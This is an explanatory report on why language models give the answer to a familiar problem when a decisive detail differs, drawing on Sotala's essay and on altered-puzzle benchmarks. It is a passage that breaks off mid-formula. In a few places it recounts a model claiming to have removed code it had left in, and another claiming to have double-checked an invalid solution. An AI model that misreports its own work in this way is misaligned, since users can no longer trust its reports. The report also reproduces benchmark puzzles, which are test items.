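# Why language models miss how a new problem differs from a familiar one, and whether fine-tuning on the failures fixes it

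## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Chat systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. These models solve many hard problems, but when a problem looks like a well-known one and differs in some way that matters, they often answer the well-known one. This report calls an answer, formula or behaviour a familiar-answer error when it fits a well-known problem but a detail of the present one makes it wrong. It calls that detail the decisive detail. Researchers disagree about whether such errors are separate gaps, which more training can fill one at a time, or symptoms of a single missing ability.

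Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, argues that language models lack this ability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can.) In one of his examples, he was planning a story with Claude about two agents of a fictional federal agency who investigate a hospital full of hostile spirits. His prompt explained that the staff were nominally happy to cooperate because the agents were law enforcement, although many of them were busy, possessed, or influenced by someone who was. Claude proposed that the agents might pose as health and safety inspectors to reach the restricted areas, even though they could have used their own legal powers. When Sotala pointed this out, Claude dropped the idea at once and attributed it to the conventions of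 undercover stories.

This is weak evidence. It is one conversation, Sotala doesn't give the version of Claude, and the right answer is debatable. A commenter noted that real officers do sometimes pose as another agency, and possessed staff seem like a decent reason not to announce yourself. Some of Sotala's other cases are stronger. Claude wrote a two- or three-year-old character with far too much self-awareness, even after a discussion of how such a child would think. Several models kept asking more than one question at a time despite instructions to ask exactly one.

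### How developers train a model

Sotala's argument turns on what training does, so a few terms have to come first.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece. Most of the model's abilities start here, and many of its habits presumably do too, since fiction often features investigators in disguise.

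Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on a much smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. To fix the hospital story this way, someone would write similar scenes in which the agents show their badges and train the model on them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model samples its own answers, an automatic check passes or fails each one, and training makes the passing answers more likely. Such a check is easy to write for arithmetic or computer code, but very hard to write for whether a plot is plausible.

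A reasoning model is a language model trained, often by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. On some models the user can switch this reasoning off, and the model may then behave quite differently, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing whether reasoning was on.

To find out what a model learned from training, researchers test it on held-out problems, which were kept out of the training set. These can still be very similar to the training problems, so researchers use a separate term, transfer, for improvement on a kind of problem that was not trained on. If a model were trained only on hospital scenes, better answers on unseen hospital scenes would show that it had learned more than the exact wording of its examples, while better answers about toddlers would be transfer.

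### The argument, premise by premise

Sotala begins by arguing that the models' training surely contained many tasks like these. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this, but it is hard to believe that Claude was trained on few stories about federal agents.

His next premise is that models still fail at simple tasks close to that material, including some that an elementary school child could do. This premise depends on the examples, which come mostly from models in use in early 2025.

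He then adds that training on these particular tasks would easily fix the failures, and emphasises that none of the tasks is impossible in principle for an LLM. He ran no training experiment, so the claim that the tasks are easy to teach is an assertion, but much of his argument depends on it. If they are easy to teach, and extensive related training still failed to teach them, then the fault looks like a failure to generalise from what the model has learned. A system with that fault will keep making mistakes whenever a new situation vaguely resembles an old one.

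From this he concludes that later success on his listed tasks, even a perfect score, will provide "zero evidence" that models are approaching general intelligence, because developers may have trained on them.

In *Kaj's shortform feed*, Sotala distinguishes two kinds of generality. The first is the range of tasks that developers can train LLMs to do, which is immense. The second is the ability to work out something new while running, which he thinks LLMs have much less of. Fixing a failure by fine-tuning adds to the first kind but may not improve the second.

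### Retrieving a template or modelling the problem

Sotala explains what goes wrong by quoting Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI, at length. According to Ruthenis, people build a detailed model of the actual problem from the bottom up. They may start from a remembered case, but they keep revising the model until it fits. He thinks an LLM instead works from the top down, retrieving the stored problem that matches best, filling in some details, and solving that one.

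On this view, progress has meant more templates, closer matches and richer filling-in, while longer reasoning lets a model gradually find a better match. Ruthenis grants that with enough templates the two methods would end up equally reliable, but he objects that relying on templates is inefficient. He compares it to covering an irregular shape with paper cut-outs when a pencil would fill it directly. The more complicated the shape, the more cut-outs you need, and he suspects that adding more may already stop helping at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023.

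The hospital story fits this picture well. The investigators need to get past uncooperative people, and the model gives them the stock solution, a disguise. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, similarly reports that models often stick to learned patterns after the context has shifted. It classes this as weak inhibitory control, psychologists' term for a poor ability to hold back a default response.

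The Decoder reported a comparison of people and models reasoning aloud, in which people changed strategy and representation more often, while models tended to produce long, repetitive, linear chains. In one task, designing a health care reform, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed very few explicit changes of strategy. This is roughly what Ruthenis would expect, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced the answer.

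Still, the account is imprecise. A model that represents the problem in front of it, but unreliably, would make many of the same mistakes. The account also doesn't limit how general a template can be. "Before using the standard plan, see whether it suits these people" could be a template too, and a model that reliably applied it would have much of what Sotala finds missing.

### Objections and replies

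A researcher writing as eggsyntax raised the hardest practical problem in the comments under Sotala's post. To say that a model fails on new problems, you have to know which problems are new to it. These models are trained on a large share of everything people have written, and eggsyntax knew of no principled way to decide what falls inside or outside that material. Test questions also leak into training data. Sotala accepted the general call for uncertainty. The objection also weakens his own premises, since closeness to the training data is no easier to measure than distance from it. One way to avoid the problem is to generate problems at random, so that they can't have appeared in the training data, and eggsyntax was building such a test.

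Earlier predictions are also relevant to the claim. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024) collected tasks on which models did badly, including puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Even the largest models solved almost none of the block puzzles once the vocabulary was disguised, which looked like strong evidence of pattern-matching. However, the disguise used English verbs ungrammatically, and some versions would have baffled a person. Within four months o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and eggsyntax shifted towards thinking that LLMs are capable of general reasoning.

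Sotala replies that he never said models couldn't learn such things. He contrasts himself with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose predictions he reads as "LLMs will never do this". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus states his position more broadly. He argues, as he says he has since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. Sotala makes the narrower prediction that developers will train away the known failures, but models will still show puzzling deficiencies in tasks they haven't been trained on. He also turns the historical point around, writing that each new generation of models has led people to hope that it does more than apply templates, and that one could say each has disappointed them.

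Seth Herd, another commenter, said that psychologists find that people generalise poorly. People who have learned a puzzle often don't apply what they learned when its names and appearance change. He argued that people generalise when they think carefully, and that training models to reason is teaching them to do the same. Someone else made a similar point about school knowledge, and someone replied that schools may just be bad at teaching. Sotala himself describes losing power at home and deciding to play a video game instead, a small example of the fixation that psychologists have long studied. A fair test therefore has to include people, because a model's failure is evidence of a gap between models and people only if people mostly get the same problem right under similar conditions.

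The most important objection for testing concerns evidence. An argument that no success can count against is not much use if people measure only success on the listed tasks. Taken literally, "zero evidence" can't be quite right, because if failing a task counts against a general ability, passing it has to count in favour, even if only by a tiny amount. Suppose you give a 30% chance that a model has the ability. You expect it to pass the published tasks 99% of the time if it has the ability, and 95% of the time if it doesn't, because its developers have read the post. A pass then moves you from 30% to about 31%. If the tasks are fresh and those figures are 90% and 30%, a pass moves you to 56%, and a failure to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Sotala can discount success on his own list and still has to explain success on someone else's.

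So the test has to look for new failures of the same kind, on simple problems that are close to familiar ones and that developers had no chance to train on. Anecdotes aren't enough, because with millions of users somebody will always find a silly mistake. The tester has to choose the problems before seeing any answers and then report how often the model fails.

Anecdotes from 2026 include both simple errors and solved open problems, even for a single model. Fu, in *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, describes recurring errors by Claude Opus 4.6 that a good high school student would spot. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned that the same model had solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay in Quanta Magazine, reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open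 problem in mathematics that May. These two results are evidence against Sotala's expectation that models would produce few novel results. They are weaker evidence about his doubts over fields where answers are hard to check, because both come from mathematics.

### What changed Sotala's mind

When he published the post, Sotala was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. A longer chain of reasoning does not help if it starts with the wrong approach. He had watched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, work on a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. Its output included several claims of double-checking the solution, but the solution still contained impossible moves.

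A commenter replied that such failures might resemble optical illusions, which one can work around with enough deliberate care, and that training on long reasoning was the only place where a model could plausibly get feedback about them. Sotala was doubtful at first, since he had tried the reasoning mode when writing fiction and seen no clear difference. Then he noticed that in his own reply he had decided to consider the matter from the opposite angle, a general-purpose move that a model could learn. It could also learn to go through its instructions one by one, or to ask repeatedly whether anything it had written was unrealistic, strange or in conflict with what came before. Because models could often correct a mistake once somebody pointed it out, prompting themselves to look for mistakes might be enough. He cut his confidence to "30% at most".

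The revision was based on an argument, not a new experiment. But it shifts the dispute to whether training can teach models a habit of checking that works on problems the training didn't cover, which experiments can answer.

The other crux he names is scaling, which means training ever larger models on more data. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without the reasoning training, had disappointed him, and he took this as a sign that size alone no longer improved generalisation much. If scaling went back to improving generalisation at its earlier rate, he would take the idea that it could lead to AGI more seriously. Eggsyntax doubted that it had ever stopped doing so, and said he had seen no numerical estimate showing a slowdown. Sotala conceded that he had no theoretical reason to expect a slowdown to last. Average scores don't settle this question very well, since a model can improve on them and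 still fail when a problem changes slightly. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures more directly, using natural variations of simple problems.

### Four steps that can fail

"The model missed the difference" can mean several things, and Sotala's examples don't all go wrong in the same place.

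A model may fail to register the decisive detail. In one story set on a planet where most people were centuries old, Sotala specified that a character was young. Claude kept giving the character decades or centuries of experience, in one case only about a thousand tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words) after the mention of age. Even in this case, it is hard to tell whether the model had lost the detail or still had it available but wrote the sentence without using it.

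Or the model may not know an alternative. Sotala retells how the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked o1 to remove an outdated function from some code. The model twice claimed to have avoided the function but returned code that still contained it. When he pressed, it suggested a replacement that didn't exist. Goertzel suspected that its training had not covered the newer version of the software.

Choosing the alternative is a separate step. When Sotala first asked Claude how one would go about solving a sliding puzzle in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Given the actual puzzle next, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. Without that opening question, it had pushed pieces around. The method was within its reach and the plain request didn't bring it out. (Some later models solved the puzzle without the hint.)

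The last step is carrying out the method. A model can choose a sensible method and still lose track of a piece on the board. In that case, more reliable bookkeeping or a computer program may be enough to fix the error.

A wrong final answer looks much the same whichever step failed. To find out which one did, an experimenter can ask the model to restate the facts, ask what other approaches exist, or give it the right method and see whether it can apply it. But these checks also give the model hints. Asking about the general method changed what Claude did with the puzzle, so a model that answers all the diagnostic questions correctly may still fail when nobody asks them.

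### What a repair can teach

If developers fine-tune a model on the hospital story until its agents always show their badges, the model could have learned any of four things.

The model might have learned only the single case, so the inspectors would return if the story were set in a school instead of a hospital. It might have learned the whole family of cases, in which characters with legal authority can usually rely on it, wherever the story takes place. It might have learned a new reflex and now have every investigator show a badge, even one who needs a disguise to catch a corrupt police chief. Or it might have learned a general habit of checking whether the usual answer fits the facts, which would also help with the toddler and the sliding puzzle.

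The reflex is easy to mistake for success, but it leads to over-correction, where the model applies the exception or suspects a trick even though the familiar answer is right. Detecting it requires minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ by one small edit that changes the right answer. For example, the investigators are federal agents in one version and amateur ghost hunters in the other. The ghost hunters have no authority, so a disguise is their more likely way in.

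Researchers can then measure selectivity, which is how much more often the model chooses the exceptional action when the decisive detail is present than when it is absent. Suppose that before training, characters show the badge in 40% of the stories about agents and 5% of those about ghost hunters, a selectivity of 35 percentage points. If training raises those figures to 95% and 90%, the model does far better on the agent stories it used to fail, but its selectivity drops to 5 points.

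Each of the four outcomes predicts a different pattern of results, at least in its pure form:

| What training taught | The trained case | New case in the same family, detail present | Same family, detail absent | A different family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single case | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The family | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A new reflex | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
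| A general habit of checking | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Real results will be percentages, which are less clear-cut than "right" and "wrong", but the table shows how little some tests can establish. An experiment that retests only the trained case can't distinguish any of the four possibilities. Adding held-out problems from the same family, all containing the decisive detail, rules out the single case but doesn't distinguish the other three. Song and colleagues remark that biases developers have reduced in one context often re-emerge in another. That would fit a repair that taught the case or the family, but their observation is general, and only results in the last two columns could show how far a given repair went.

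## Altered versions of famous puzzles

Famous puzzles are useful for finding familiar-answer errors. A riddle that appears on Wikipedia and several puzzle sites is almost certainly in a model's training data, along with its solution. A researcher can change one detail so that the well-known solution no longer works, then check whether the model answers the altered puzzle or the original.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Princeton University edited 97 famous puzzles to make each one trivial. If a model solves the original but fails the edited version, difficulty can't explain the failure.

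### One digit in the chameleon puzzle

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. The counts 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. At every meeting, two of the colours lose one chameleon each and the third gains two. Gaining two changes the remainder in the same way as losing one, because the two changes differ by 3. So every meeting moves all three remainders down by one (with 0 going round to 2), and since they start out all different, they stay all different. If every chameleon were the same colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, which all leave remainder 0, so no sequence of meetings can produce that result.

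Changing one digit, so that the puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, makes the purple and yellow groups equal. Anyone who notices this can solve the puzzle without using remainders, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all thirty turn maroon.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the remainders anyway. It found that they rule out an all-purple or all-yellow island but not an all-maroon one, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. The answer is right, but the argument doesn't support it, because failing to rule out an outcome doesn't show how to reach it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also used the remainders, but it got the remainder of 47 wrong and answered no.

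### What the third version is for

A model that solves the original puzzle but fails the edited version might be repeating what it has read, or it might just be bad at the edited problem, even if it looks easy to us. To separate the two explanations, Malek and colleagues added a third version, which keeps the edited logic but changes the setting. In one example, there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. If each Spurs fan meets a different Arsenal fan, everyone ends up supporting Chelsea. A model that solves this but fails the edited puzzle with 15, 15 and 17 chameleons evidently can spot two equal groups, so it most likely failed because the edited puzzle resembles the famous one.

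You learn less from comparing the original with the third version, because both the logic and the wording have changed. A fourth version, with the original logic in a new setting, would show how much of a model's success on the original comes from having read the solution. Malek and colleagues didn't include such a version, but other researchers have tested one.

These versions don't all test the same thing. Only an edit that changes the answer and leaves the rest of the wording familiar directly tests whether a model notices a decisive detail. A reworded puzzle with the same answer tests whether the model recognises the problem when it is phrased differently. A model that fails this test has failed to generalise, but it hasn't missed a detail that changes the answer, since the famous solution is still correct.

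### Scores on the three versions

Human graders marked ten models on all 97 puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell furthest, from 79.4% on the originals to 17.5% on the trivial versions, and GPT-4o did about as badly (75.3% to 19.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, went from 93.8% to 62.9%. OpenAI's o3, also a reasoning model, held up best, at 87.6% and 74.2%. (Malek and colleagues give the range of the gaps as 9.1 to 54 points, but their own scores make it 13.4 to 61.9.)

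They wrote the third version for only 64 of the puzzles, those whose answer is a number or a choice between categories. These are the percentages correct on those 64:

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
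| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models scored higher on the edited logic in a new setting than in the familiar one, by 5 to 19 points. o3's five-point difference is only about three puzzles and could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all nine models improving. On these puzzles, o3 also did no worse on the edited versions than on the originals. Reasoning didn't reliably help, since the "Thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored well below the ordinary one.

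The two sets of scores are inconsistent, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 6 of the 97 originals in the first set and about 18 of the 64 in the second, even though those 64 are among the 97. The runs or the marking must have differed, so it's only safe to compare scores within one set.

A bigger problem is that the puzzles were selected based on how models answered them. The instructions told the people writing the edits to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer, and to try another edit if they didn't. For the new settings, a language model rewrote the puzzle, and the researchers kept the result only if the same model could then solve it. This doesn't mean there is no gap, but the gap is probably larger than it would be for edits picked at random, and the scores don't measure how often a model would fail after an ordinary change.

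### Signs of the old solution

The written answers give more direct evidence. Four annotators read them and marked "context corruption", meaning anything wrong or superfluous that belonged to the original puzzle or its solution. In the extreme case, called "delirium", the model reached a wrong answer through a solution almost identical to the original one. The annotators left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

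They found such leftovers in 38 of o1's 97 answers, 22 of them delirium. The figures were 34 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 76 and 31 for GPT-4o. Leftovers appeared in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. The selection inflates these shares too, since the writers were looking for this kind of mistake, but most of the errors in this set are still familiar-answer errors rather than random slips.

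Some answers also help show where the failure occurs. In one river-crossing puzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg and the boat carries 100 kg. The altered version raises the limit to 300 kg, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and wrote that 290 kg was within the limit, but then said that they couldn't all go at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and gave a solution with five crossings. It still followed the plan for the original puzzle after stating the new limit and doing the relevant sum.

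In another puzzle, there are two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left. The original has only ducks, and its answer is three. o1 still answered three, claiming that the chicken was one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

### When the edit itself is the problem

Some answers marked wrong on these sets are less clearly wrong. In one of Malek and colleagues' edited puzzles, a man in the dark has a drawer of blue, black and red socks, and the question is how many he must take out to have one sock for each foot. The official answer is two, but o1 answered four, which guarantees a matching pair. Many people would also assume that he wants his socks to match.

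Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models on them. o3 did best with 89 correct (60%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (54%), while GPT-4o managed 30%. Five open-weight models ranged from 22% for Mistral 7B to 50% for Qwen 2.5 7B, which surprisingly scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grading differences may help explain this, since people graded the closed models and another language model graded the open ones. The researchers describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect and say that people do much better than models on the variants, but they give no figures for either, so it's hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the edits.

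They also compare "thinking" and "non-thinking" models from each company. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. The gap was much smaller for Claude, where the newer model solved 37 puzzles that the older one missed but failed on 25 that the older one solved. Each pair consists of two different models rather than one model with reasoning switched on and off, so the comparison can't isolate what reasoning contributes.

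One altered puzzle shows how much depends on the exact wording. In the usual version, three ants sit on the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random, which gives a 3/4 chance of a collision. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is zero. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, but one of them wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It had detected the odd wording and treated it as a mistake. That was a sensible guess, because nobody can pick a single fixed direction at random. Scores alone don't distinguish this kind of error from missing the change entirely.

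In the second puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of "fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the well-known riddle, the lions have starved for years and are dead. All three models picked the lions, reasoning that they would be dead or too weak to hurt him, which is plainly false after three days. The official answer is the first room, presumably because the fires are in fireplaces. That answer is also disputable, but the models still made a real error by carrying over the familiar riddle's answer.

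To classify the errors, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split the open models' written solutions into steps and judged each step's premise and conclusion. About half the steps were sound, and roughly 25 to 35% reached a wrong conclusion. Among the faulty premises, the most common fault was too little evidence (24 to 27%), followed by assumptions that the puzzle doesn't support (21 to 23%) and distortions of its clues (18 to 22%). Remembering the original puzzle could easily cause the last two. However, the categories describe a step's logic and not its origin, so they can't be used to measure how often the original puzzle caused the error. GPT-4o did the larger-scale sorting and agreed with the human annotators only 71% of the time.

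### A stricter set

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried harder to exclude ambiguous puzzles. Their test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, plus some with pictures. Seventeen people collected brain teasers and children's puzzles and altered them. Each new version had to require a completely different idea, have only one reasonable answer, and look as much like the original as possible. At least one of six moderators then checked each pair.

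In one pair of puzzles, two cars set out at the same time from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours, if they drive towards each other, but never meet if they drive away from each other.

Models from early 2025 scored an average of 52 percentage points lower on the altered versions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 86% to 25%, and o1, the best on the altered versions, from 86% to 30%. Reasoning did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 27% on the altered problems with reasoning off and 25% with it on.

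Some of this may come from the 32 problems, out of 158, that have no solution. Models may treat every puzzle as solvable, and DeepSeek-R1 identified fewer than a tenth of these as unsolvable. But its score on the other altered problems is still at most about 28%.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the models were correcting what looked like typing errors. They told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and asked them to follow the literal wording. o1's score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 41%, so it may have been treating some of the edits as typing errors. But on average the altered scores rose by only about 5 points, still 47 points below the scores on the originals. The instruction might not have fully stopped the models from correcting the wording, but such corrections don't look like the main explanation.

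### Edits that make the problem harder

The puzzle studies don't rule out the possibility that any change to a familiar text throws a model off, whether or not it changes how to solve the problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* by editing 279 hard problems from high-school mathematics competitions in two ways. Both edits change the answer, but the original method still works after the first and fails after the second.

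OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after edits that left the method intact and 78.5% after edits that broke it. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models did worse when the edit broke the method, and most lost only a little when it didn't. So changing a number in a familiar problem isn't enough to cause a large drop, at least for these models.

The second kind of edit also deliberately makes the problems harder, unlike the chameleon puzzle, which is trivial. Annotators raised the degrees of polynomials, for example, or made numbers too large to check every case. A model that noticed every change would still lose points, so the drop from 95% to 78.5% isn't a measure of how well models notice changes.

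You have to read the solutions to find out how many of the errors came from the old method. Huang and colleagues read 20 incorrect solutions from each of two models, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight solutions) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five) to memorised assumptions or methods. They expect this problem to become more prominent as stronger models make fewer mistakes of other kinds. That is plausible, but a difference of three solutions is too small to show it.

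In one of their examples, the original and edited problems are nearly identical. In the original, ten people sit at a round table, three of them chosen at random give presentations, and the task is to find the chance that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. Each of the three is equally likely to be there, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36.

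Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition correctly, then reduced it to "all three sit consecutively" and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind. Because the model gave the familiar answer on only some attempts at the same text, it is hard to say simply that it can or can't notice the difference.

### New wording, same answer

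The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. *HOW RELIABLE ARE LLMS WHEN IT COMES TO PLAYING DICE?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested newer ones, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on probability problems. In each of eight pairs of models, one wrote out its reasoning and the other did not. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the second set, with 84%.

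Avena and colleagues also compared classic paradoxes with disguised versions that keep the same structure. Malek and colleagues left out this fourth version. The models were almost perfect on the classics, except for Simpson's paradox (in which a trend in every group reverses when you combine the groups), but did more than 20% worse on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original despite the disguise, so the comparison may understate how much models rely on recognising it. Avena and colleagues left one problem out of this comparison because its new version took more work than the original.

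Even in 2026, language models' success on famous paradoxes seems to come partly from recognising them. This is not evidence about whether they notice details that change the answer, because only one of the problems reverses the original answer.

In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch. You should, because your first choice is wrong two thirds of the time, and whenever it is, the car is behind the remaining door.

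In the altered version of the Monty Hall problem, the goats are sheep, and you want one of them instead of the car. That sheep is worth a fortune, and you can recognise it but the host can't. After you choose a door, he opens another door that hides a sheep, picking at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep. Should you switch?

- If you picked the valuable sheep (chance 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one.
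- If you picked the ordinary sheep, he couldn't have revealed it, so this case is out.
- If you picked the car (chance 1/3), he had two sheep to choose from and revealed the ordinary one half the time, which gives 1/6.

The first case is twice as likely as the last, so the player already has the valuable sheep with probability 2/3 and should stay. Several models answered "switch." This looks like a familiar-answer error, but it's only one example. The problem is also hard, and many people get even the classic version wrong, so the models could have miscalculated rather than remembered the familiar answer.

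Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, found that performance also depended on wording in a more practical task. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to turn descriptions of eleven well-known scheduling and placement problems into programs. Claude 4 captured all eleven correctly in their original form. The best result fell to eight when the researchers moved the problems to new settings, and to five when they also added a misleading sentence.

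One of the original puzzles is about producing cars with different options, and all three models correctly used a separate required number for each type of car. When the puzzle was changed to be about knapsacks, all three used a single total instead. The two descriptions are about equally vague about whether each type has its own number, so recall of the familiar solution probably helped the models on the original.

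The results with the misleading sentences are harder to interpret. One disguised Sudoku came with an added instruction to maximise the number of queens' garments on the board. The models wrote programs to maximise something, and the researchers counted this as a mistake because the underlying puzzle requires only a valid arrangement. But the models had been told to maximise something, so trying to do so isn't obviously wrong.

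### Alice's brother

Nezhurina and colleagues tell a model how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then ask how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. This problem isn't an edited version of a classic puzzle. Its versions differ only in the numbers of brothers and sisters, and the same method solves them all.

Most of the models without reasoning training solved the puzzle less than 40% of the time, but GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Accuracy varied widely around these averages. For example, GPT-4 was almost always right with one set of numbers and almost always wrong with another.

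The team then asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question but doesn't require taking the brother's perspective. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on these, so neither the arithmetic nor the language was the obstacle. They could do each part but could not reliably combine them. This fits Sotala's general complaint about brittle reasoning better than his claim about familiar answers, because there is no decisive detail to miss when only the numbers change.

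Reasoning models did better, but unevenly. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning, scored 94% on a standard mathematics test but 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied much less, although their training data may have included similar problems.

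That suspicion has some support. The Alice problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out the next month, was almost perfect on both the original and a version with Bob in place of Alice. But its accuracy dropped sharply on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. To see whether training on the problem could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original, mixed with general instruction data. Before training, the model got almost nothing right. Afterwards, it was nearly perfect on most versions of the original. It also did well with Bob, so it had learned more than the exact wording of its examples, but it still did poorly when both children appeared.

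## Everyday choices and clinical cases with a decisive detail

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread across social media. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

The familiar problem here is an everyday choice about how to get somewhere close by, rather than a famous puzzle. The usual answer is to walk, but the decisive detail is the person's errand. The question states the errand, and the model has to infer that the trip is pointless without the car.

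In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question ten times through Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Only five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right.

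Most of the wrong answers said that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. A few came closer to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that you might have to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Some of the right answers had equally poor reasoning. Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, chose driving in four runs on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

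Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% of them chose driving. Seven models did better than that, GPT-5 roughly matched it, and 45 did worse. So most of the models did have a problem, but the question is harder than it looks, at least for people clicking through it quickly. The percentages also measure different things, since the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly, while GPT-5's score of seven out of ten means that the same model gave different answers to the same text.

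In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have their reasoning switched off. The 53-model test only partly supports this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model without reasoning, was right every time.

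Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the question no longer works because it has been on Reddit and models have learned it. If so, you can now learn very little from a right answer to this exact question.

### A model that always says "drive"

Even without that problem, a right answer would not show whether the model had noticed the decisive detail, because a model that tells everyone to drive, whatever their errand, gets the car wash question right every time.

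Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, propose asking a second question, in which the person is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card and so can walk. This distinguishes a model that chose driving because the car had to be there, which should change its answer, from one that always says "drive".

Their measure is selectivity, which in symbols is

S = pA − pR

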